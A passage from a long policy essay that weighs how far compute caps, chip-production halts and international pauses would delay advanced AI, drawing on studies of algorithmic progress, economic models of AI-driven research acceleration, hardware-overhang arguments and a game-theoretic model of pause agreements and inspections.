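The study has some serious gaps, most of which Barnett points out himself. He counts only published experiments, which usually follow failed attempts that nobody reports. Many of the original experiments were small, and other people later used far more compute to confirm that the methods worked in large models. He also leaves out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened, and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. These gaps could make him underestimate how much compute innovation requires. But the researchers he studied had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

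His results are good evidence that people can invent useful methods with little compute, but much weaker evidence that they can tell which methods are useful without trying them at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Economic models give widely different estimates of how much research slows when compute for such trials is scarce.

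### Gains that appear only at large scale

A cap might weaken algorithmic progress in another way. The table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the proportion varied with the size of the run for the most important improvement of the past decade.

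Researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced its components, one at a time, with older versions to measure how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Even after they added generous estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100 times, far below the 22,000 times implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

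Gundlach and colleagues next trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, at a range of sizes. The transformers' efficiency advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that an early kind of transformer was 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

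Chinchilla scaling, a later change in how developers divided compute between larger models and more data, also mattered more in bigger runs. By this estimate, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

Measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. A series of models that all use the same modern design but get bigger each year would seem to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the design's advantage over LSTMs grows with size. The same models would show no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer of equal size, since their advantage would stay at a factor of two. Some of the improvement that other studies credit to new ideas may therefore come from using old ideas in larger training runs, and a cap on computing power would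 stop that part.

How much this lengthens a delay is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency grew perhaps only 20-fold over about a decade. At that rate, algorithms would take about 21 years, rather than 5.7, to become 500 times as efficient. The 21-year figure is best read as an illustration of how slow progress can be when compute stays fixed at a low level, because a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger than such a run and leaves developers with all the benefits that the transformer has at that larger size.

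There are also reasons to doubt the extrapolation. The largest transformers in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and the 2023 estimates are for training runs thousands of times larger than any the team performed. The team also did not test changes to training data or any methods introduced after 2023. Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved a great deal without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains that depend on scale. If most future progress comes from data, a cap may do less to slow it.

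If Gundlach and colleagues are right, however, a cap would hinder research more than Barnett's count suggests. An idea that would greatly improve large models might barely help a small one, or even make it worse. Researchers who could never test the idea on a large model would have no reason to keep working on it.

### Old and new software on old and new machines

Chess offers an independent check, because people can still run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Fritz won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, can play at that level with about one-fiftieth of the computing power Fritz used, which works out to a software gain of about 20 percent a year. Running Fritz on modern hardware would cut the cost of playing that well by much more than a factor of a thousand, so by this measure hardware has improved much more than software.

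Better software was essential, however, for playing chess as well as the best programs of 2015, because no practical amount of hardware makes the 1995 software that good. LSTMs likewise fall further behind transformers as the standard rises. The chess figures are for computing during a game, whereas the language model rates are for training, so the two aren't directly comparable.

In other fields, the relative contributions of algorithms and hardware vary. Ho and colleagues describe a contest between programs for solving logic puzzles, in which 2019 software on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as software from around 2000 did on 2019 computers. They also report a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, which found that for problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 percent improved faster than hardware, while many others hardly improved at all. The threefold yearly gain for language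 models is fast by these standards, and it may not last.

None of these comparisons shows what programmers would have achieved if their computers had stopped improving. Stockfish's developers test changes by making versions of the program play thousands of games against each other, which would have taken far longer on the machines of 1995. If chips had stopped improving then, developers would have had to find the better software on slow machines, whereas a cap imposed now would leave them with everything they had already learned from fast ones.

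## What economic models say a compute slowdown would do

Compute has grown throughout the history of AI, so nobody can observe how fast algorithms would improve if it stopped growing. Economists have instead built models of AI research, fitted them to data from this period of growth, and used them to estimate the effects of a slowdown. In these models, a freeze on compute delays a given level of AI by a few years, by centuries, or barely at all, because AI systems take over the research. The results differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how much researchers, human or artificial, can achieve without more experiments.

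### A model in which progress follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress with a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months.

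The model has two equations. The first is *Y* = *F*(*AC*), where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. *AC* is therefore effective compute, and *F* is whatever rule turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1−*b*) × *E*^*l*

The left side is how fast efficiency is rising. *E* is experimental compute, and *k* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent *l* measures how much extra *E* helps. If *l* is 1, doubling *E* doubles the speed of improvement. If *l* is smaller, doubling *E* increases the speed by less, for example because parallel experiments duplicate each other. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *kE*^*l*/*A*^*b*. If *b* is 0, the same experimental compute produces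 the same percentage improvement every year. If *b* is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage improvement that the same compute produces.

Efficiency can therefore keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if *E* keeps growing too. When it does, the growth rate of *A* settles at *l*/*b* times that of *E*. Compute then drives progress directly through larger training runs and indirectly through experiments. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

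The proportionality also requires *F* to be a power law, which means that each 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the steady growth of both compute and time horizons since 2019. They estimate this percentage at about 0.45, so doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

Under the equations, a cap on training runs would slow the growth of time horizons less than a limit on all AI chips. Suppose a law stops training runs from growing but lets developers keep adding chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put *l*/*b* at about 0.95 for OpenAI. With that value, experiments supply nearly half the growth in effective compute, so the cap would cut the growth of time horizons by about half. A limit on total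 chips would eventually stop nearly all of that growth.

### The test and the forecast

If *F* is a power law, models that share a training method but differ in size should fall on a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

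This gave 30 data points. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text instead of giving the larger ones more. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The result is decent evidence for the first equation over the range of sizes in the two families, but no evidence for the second, because comparing finished models can't show whether their developers needed experimental compute to find the methods.

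The forecast uses a projection of OpenAI's compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In the projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The forecast also assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving as before, so it describes slower growth in spending rather than a stall in chip technology.

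On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033, and would delay 80 percent reliability on the same tasks by seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer still, and AI would reach 50 percent reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

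Some of these inputs are out of date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) reports METR's revised figures from January 2026, which show time horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023. Faster growth brings the milestones forward and leaves less progress to be made after any slowdown. It also weakens the derivation, which assumes a constant growth rate. OpenAI has also raised its compute plans, so the slowdown may come later or be milder. The dates of 2029 and 2033 are no longer good forecasts, though the proportional relationship could still be right.

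An older forecast, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, went wrong in a similar way. It described a scenario in which memory chips kept improving much more slowly than processors. Processors would then spend so long waiting for data that training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers had used the workarounds listed in the article, such as stacking memory chips and rewriting software to fetch data less often.

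### If experimental compute stopped growing altogether

Whitfill and colleagues do not calculate the effect of a complete compute freeze, but their second equation can be solved exactly for that case. The results below are calculated from that equation and do not come from their paper.

If *E* is constant, *A*^*b* rises by the same amount every year. Let *A*₀ be efficiency when the freeze begins and *g* its growth rate at that moment. After *t* years, efficiency is

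*A*(*t*) = *A*₀(1 + *bgt*)^(1/*b*)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year when the freeze begins, so *g* is ln 3, or about 1.1. The earlier example of a cap on training runs required methods 500 times as efficient.

| Value of *b* | Gain after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years to a 500-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant rate) | 3× | 243× | 59,000× | 5.7 |
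| 0.5 | 2.4× | 14× | 42× | 39 |
| 1 | 2.1× | 6.5× | 12× | about 450 |

The three cases look similar after one year but differ enormously after ten, so a government that froze compute could not tell for some time how well the policy was working. These differences also matter for the earlier calculation based on Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which gave a delay of about six years by assuming that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. If *b* is 0.5, algorithms alone would take about 900 years to close the same gap.

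Reducing experimental compute would have a larger effect than freezing it. If *l* is 1, a tenfold cut divides the initial growth rate by ten and makes every wait in the table ten times longer.

The figures of 39 and 450 years are not predictions, partly because *b* is so uncertain. Economists usually estimate the ratio *l*/*b*. Tadepalli collects central estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, both from Ho and Whitfill, and 0.83 for computer chess from another study. If *l* is 1, these imply that *b* is 0.53, 0.79 and 1.2, and a smaller *l* would lower all three in proportion. The values in the table are therefore reasonable, but the range for language models alone implies a wait of 17 to 320 years for a 500-fold gain. Some studies, including Tadepalli's own, measure research input by counting staff, so their estimates do not directly give the *b* in an equation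 that contains only compute.

The estimate also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. If research inputs tripled each year and algorithms improved threefold, *l*/*b* is 1, and the 500-fold gain takes about 450 years when *l* is 1. If the same inputs produced a tenfold yearly improvement, which is Epoch AI's best guess, *b* is 0.48 and the gain takes 17 years. The wait is shorter because faster past progress implies both a higher starting rate of improvement and more slowly diminishing returns.

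The equation itself may also not hold after a freeze. It assumes that *b* stays the same over a 500-fold range, that researchers keep looking for the same kinds of improvement and, most importantly, that extra researchers contribute nothing.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Researchers who are short of compute can partly compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to their second equation and find that halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because the number of researchers grows slowly. Labour could matter much more if AI systems supplied it, since a company could then run thousands of additional AI researchers.

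How much progress researchers could make with limited compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. When σ is 0, the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, as a delivery company needs one driver for each van. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute limits the speed of progress, however many researchers there are.

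The standard formula for research effort is [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where *K* is research compute, *L* is labour and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. The weights of ½ reflect an assumption that the two inputs matter equally today. With *K* and *L* both set to 1 at present, the formula gives the following speeds of algorithmic progress, as multiples of today's speed.

| σ | Unlimited labour, same compute | Same labour, a tenth of the compute | Ten times the labour, a tenth of the compute |
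|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.10× | 0.10× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 0.18× | 0.20× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 0.28× | 0.60× |
| 1 | no maximum | 0.32× | 1× |
| 2.58 | no maximum | 0.46× | 3.5× |

With the current number of researchers, a tenfold cut in compute more than halves the speed of progress at every σ in the table. σ matters far more once labour becomes plentiful. When σ is 2.58, ten times the labour more than makes up for the cut, but when σ is 0.5, it barely helps.

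Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted their spending towards it strongly enough to give an estimate of 2.58.

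They then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If so, the relevant input is research compute divided by the compute used in a leading training run. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, because training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that adding researchers is useless without also adding more large experiments.

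The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment must be to be useful. There are also only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu describe the first result as robust, but one alternative way of calculating the price of compute lowers the estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

They also assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both values could be wrong.

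### The case for a software-only acceleration

If AI can do research as well as people, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Progress could then speed up without new hardware, which economists call a software-only acceleration or software intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, when labour and compute are substitutes, progress accelerates if *l* is greater than *b*, meaning that research speeds up faster than ideas get harder to find. When they are complements, *b* would have to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

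In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought argues that a shortage of compute probably would not stop the acceleration until late. He objects to borrowing σ from other industries, such as an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies that unlimited researchers could speed up AI progress only about sixfold. Such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an acceleration would multiply AI labour by many powers of ten.

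They also describe only the effect of hiring more workers, not the effect of workers becoming smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best. He finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of compute would have little effect until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

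He also argues that when an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it halves the compute needed to experiment on such models too. The same chips can then run twice as many experiments, as well as more AI researchers. If experiments and researchers increase together, it matters little how well one can replace the other.

One reply is that researchers want to experiment on models near the frontier, which keep getting bigger. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ of 0, but weaker evidence that algorithms would keep improving under a freeze, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of that progress to methods whose benefits grew as training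 runs got larger.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. This fits poorly with Davidson's hope that AI researchers could learn enough from ever smaller trials. Barnett's catalogue of innovations that needed little compute fits that hope better, though the catalogue has the gaps already described.

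Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI will increase effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Davidson and Houlden consider a milder outcome in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress that much. Both sets of numbers are judgements, and even the more optimistic ones leave it far from certain that AI researchers could overcome a freeze on chips.

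According to Tadepalli, software must improve AI in two ways for progress to accelerate on fixed compute. AI must become able to perform a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will limit progress. It must also come to need less compute to run, or the fixed stock of chips will support too few AI researchers. He calculates a return for each improvement, meaning the number of doublings gained from one doubling of cumulative research, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

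His central estimates, 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for the cost of running AI, barely meet both conditions for an explosion. When he varied the inputs at random across the published range, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

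In Tadepalli's model, a smaller stock of chips slows progress at every stage but does not change whether progress eventually accelerates, because the number of chips does not appear in either condition for acceleration. If AI does most of the research and parallel work causes no duplication, halving the chips roughly doubles the time each improvement takes, so a limit could delay progress in proportion to its strictness.

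### What AI contributed to AI research by 2026

Whether the acceleration has begun depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research on the next. Cunningham and colleagues measure these improvements with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on a scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, and estimate that multiplying effective compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the index. On these figures, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15 percent.

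Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models to see whether AI has reached that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Studies from the time of the older model found no clear gain in engineers' productivity, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is well below the threshold. The researchers also think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point seems to be growing.

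The threshold would fall from 15 to about 7 percent if algorithms improved tenfold a year with the same growth in research inputs, and a real gain of 9 percent would then exceed it. But research inputs may have grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore inconclusive until companies publish better figures on algorithmic progress and research inputs.

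Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far less than Anthropic's engineers claimed. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for models from 2025. Such judgement could reduce the number of experiments needed, which would help a developer with limited compute.

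In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements early but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent. If that pattern holds for research on large models, more copies of today's AI would not make up for lost compute for long. But the result comes from a single small task, and the next models may be better at it.

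Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens if better algorithms help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. In an extreme version, capability stops rising soon after training compute does, no matter how good the algorithms become, and even a huge number of AI researchers could not raise it further. But they point out that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their training runs kept growing. Under a lasting limit, developers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers with few chips already do.

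## What happens when a limit is lifted

A limit on compute may end because a treaty expires, a new government drops the limit or a country breaks it. If chips or ideas have accumulated in the meantime, developers may then progress much faster than before. The main argument that restraint backfires is that a pause might postpone AGI but make its arrival more sudden, leaving less time to notice and correct problems.

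*Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the research project AI Impacts, defines an overhang as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. If the software comes first, early systems are expensive and stay rare. Researchers also use the term in other ways. *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. This second definition concerns training new systems rather than running finished ones, and a limit can affect the two differently.

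### Why a late AGI might arrive suddenly

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg responded to people who expected cheap hardware to produce AGI within a few decades. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarizes their argument. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI. They suspected that AGI depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably could not match a thousand people working for ten years.

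If hardware is the obstacle, the first AGI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford. They will have little left to run more copies, and further progress will have to wait for more chips. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AGI, or run it much faster than a human thinks, and use it to improve AI. Shulman and Sandberg therefore expected an early AGI to bring fairly gradual change and a late one to bring abrupt change.

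The overhang comes from hardware improving while software lags behind, so slowing hardware could reduce it. Sandberg lists a deliberate slowdown of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and faster chips, among the possible precautions, but doubts that anyone would want to do it. He also considers solving the software problem early, while hardware is still scarce, but thinks that would be very hard.

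Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also opposed faster hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he thought it would bring AGI sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It would also enlarge the overhang, which would leave less time to respond, make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach, and give small and possibly careless projects a better chance. He thought one possible benefit was that a sudden transition is more likely to leave a single authority in control. His conclusion assumes that the world is fairly safe until AGI arrives. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the summary, questions this because other dangers might destroy civilization first.

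In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. He thought an early arrival made slow improvement more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

In the LessWrong discussion of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader found Altman's argument confusing because developers in 2023 could still increase their compute a great deal, so an AGI that arrived very soon would leave plenty of room to scale up. The reader also distinguished ten years of continued work from a ten-year halt followed by a quick build. AGI arrives after ten years in both cases, but only the halt stops developers from using new chips as they appear. Altman's argument is therefore much stronger against a halt than against slow, steady progress. Altman also wrote in the essay that leading developers might at some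 point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models.

A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* calculates that even 1 percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. According to a later comment by the article's author, OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. These plans and deals are good evidence that fear of an overhang was not guiding OpenAI's decisions, but they don't show that the fear is mistaken. Anyone who shares it has a reason to want fewer chips.

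### Idle chips and untested ideas

A ban on using chips for advanced AI lets them pile up if factories keep making them, while a ban on making chips prevents this. A three-year halt of each kind illustrates the difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If each year this stock doubled and algorithmic efficiency tripled, effective compute without a limit would grow sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years.

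Once a halt ends, faster progress may make up some of the lost time (recovered delay). The rest is lasting delay. The table assumes that after the initial jump, growth returns to sixfold per year.

| Three-year policy | Stock at the end, in H100-equivalents | Gain in algorithms | Jump in usable effective compute when the halt ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 160 million | 27× | none | none |
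| Halt in use, research stops | 160 million | none | 8× | 1.8 years |
| Halt in use, research continues | 160 million | 27× | 216× | none |
| Halt in production, research continues | 20 million | 27× | none | 1.2 years |
| Halt in production, research slows | 20 million | 9× | none at first | 1.8 years |

The third row shows the worst outcome for people who want a gradual transition. Researchers keep finding better methods through theory and small experiments, but nobody is allowed to use them at scale. When the halt ends, developers get three years of improvements in both hardware and algorithms in the time it takes to do a new training run. The policy has delayed nothing in the long run. If an AGI can run on a single H100, as Carlsmith's central estimate implies, the stock of hardware could run 160 million copies instead of 20 million.

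A halt in production works differently because developers can keep using their existing chips. AI keeps improving, though more slowly, and AGI might arrive before the halt ends. Davidson and Houlden model roughly this situation by holding compute constant while AI systems improve the software. If AGI has not arrived by the end of the halt, there is still no sudden increase in hardware, because factories need time to build up the stock of chips.

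However, researchers who are short of chips may accumulate promising methods that they cannot test properly, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important recent methods help mainly in large training runs. In the last row of the table, algorithms end up a third as efficient as they would have been. If researchers already have the missing methods and lack only the hardware to test them, they could make up that factor of three after the halt, and the lasting delay would fall from 1.8 years to 1.2. Chip designers might also have several years of unbuilt designs ready. Both backlogs would probably take longer to use than a stockpile of finished chips, since someone would still have to build the hardware and run the tests.

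The example probably overstates how many chips would pile up under a complete ban on use, because few companies would keep buying chips they could not switch on. Leading developers do not seem to have many idle chips now. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reports that several feared they had bought too little compute. The stock is more likely to keep growing under a narrower ban that stops developers from training more capable models but lets them serve customers with existing ones. Those customers would pay for new chips, which developers could switch to training when the ban ended.

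### Whether the jump would happen, and whether it matters

Other technologies offer little support for the idea that progress catches up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks at technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines, and finds no clear case. Land speed records came closest, with a partial catch-up that did not last. But as a reader of the post objected, progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which could keep getting cheaper throughout a pause.

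AI's own history provides better evidence that an overhang is possible. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, before ChatGPT came out in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips fairly easily. This capacity let AI companies expand much faster than if they had needed to build a chip industry from nothing, although no ban had created it.

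MIRI rejects the conclusion that developers should hurry to avoid a hardware overhang. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, MIRI argues that intelligence may have thresholds. The step from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but other animals had no time to adapt. Likewise, an AI that takes up much of the world's computing power might find algorithms and chip designs that soon make a thousand faster and smarter AIs possible. If so, using every chip as soon as it is available doesn't ensure a gradual transition.

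Training also creates an overhang. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs nearly 60,000 H100s at full speed. When it ends, the developer can use the same chips to run nearly 60,000 copies of an AI that needs one H100 per copy. This would happen with or without a pause, which is a good reason to doubt that developing AI quickly prevents an overhang. But a pause that let the stock of chips grow could still allow many more copies.

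MIRI also objects that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building AIs sooner does not solve that problem. Soares has argued that alignment needs serial effort, meaning work in which each step depends on the one before. Shulman and Sandberg said much the same about AI research in general. If Soares is right, three extra years are valuable even if AI capabilities later catch up completely, because researchers could not do the same work in a few months by hiring more people.

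Others argue that safety researchers learn most from the newest systems. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. AI Impacts describes a similar worry, that rapid growth after a pause would give researchers less time with each new generation of models and society less time to get used to them. If faster progress later makes up for a delay, the value of that delay therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from existing models.

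### How much of a pause lasts in a model

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a theoretical paper dated November 2026, makes it possible to calculate how much delay would survive a pause. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period according to

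d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

*K* is a developer's total compute, *x* is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and φ measures how much more productive research becomes as AI improves. The exponent of ½ is the elasticity of research with respect to compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed of progress. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and that the whole period takes 18 months at full speed.

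If the pause comes at the start of the period, these assumptions give the following results.

| Length of pause | Time from restart to finish | Lasting delay | Recovered delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | none | none |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 14.4 months |

Developers can make up at most 18 months of a pause, because the remaining work would have taken that long without one. A longer pause therefore causes more lasting delay, but it also makes the transition more abrupt. After a 36-month pause, the transition takes only a fifth of its original length.

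In Gan's simulations, longer pauses are nevertheless much safer. The chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if two countries race, 27 percent if both pause for a year and 7 percent if they pause for two, provided that they keep doing safety research. Gan assumes that safety research is as productive on old models as on new ones, and that faster progress does not make each gain in capability more dangerous. Both assumptions favour pausing, and people who worry about an overhang would dispute them. The low figures also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79 percent.

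After a pause, developers could keep to their original pace and use the rest of their compute for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that if compute quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late would need only one eighth of its compute, instead of half, to repeat its original path. A competitive developer would probably not hold back voluntarily, but a government could lift a limit in stages and preserve most of the delay.

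### Why an agreement might fail before the pause ends

*Agreements Have a Clock* is mainly about whether two rival countries could keep a pause going. In its main example, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up takes this long because about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source of progress disappears as the gap closes.

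Suppose both countries agree to stop, and the follower secretly starts again. If it restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but the follower has far more compute when it restarts. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect a secret project and respond.

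Inspections can discourage cheating if they are likely enough to catch it in time. With the payoffs Gan chose, inspectors must discover a secret project at an average rate of at least 0.383/*w* per month, where *w* is the number of months available to respond. Each country will pay for a rate of at most 0.0556, because beyond that it would rather race. The two rates are equal 18.9 months into the pause, when *w* is 6.89 months. After that, the countries would no longer both choose to keep a planned three-year agreement.

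If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if they cost twice as much, it could not begin. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of verified safety research would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5. An agreement is harder for closely matched rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the original cost of inspections.

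None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, and took the 18-month period and the follower's lag from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The payoffs are also based on milder risks than the simulations are. With the simulated risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A breakout can succeed in the model because Gan assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, for example because a country could use it against its rival. The leader still reaches the final level of AI first, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months.

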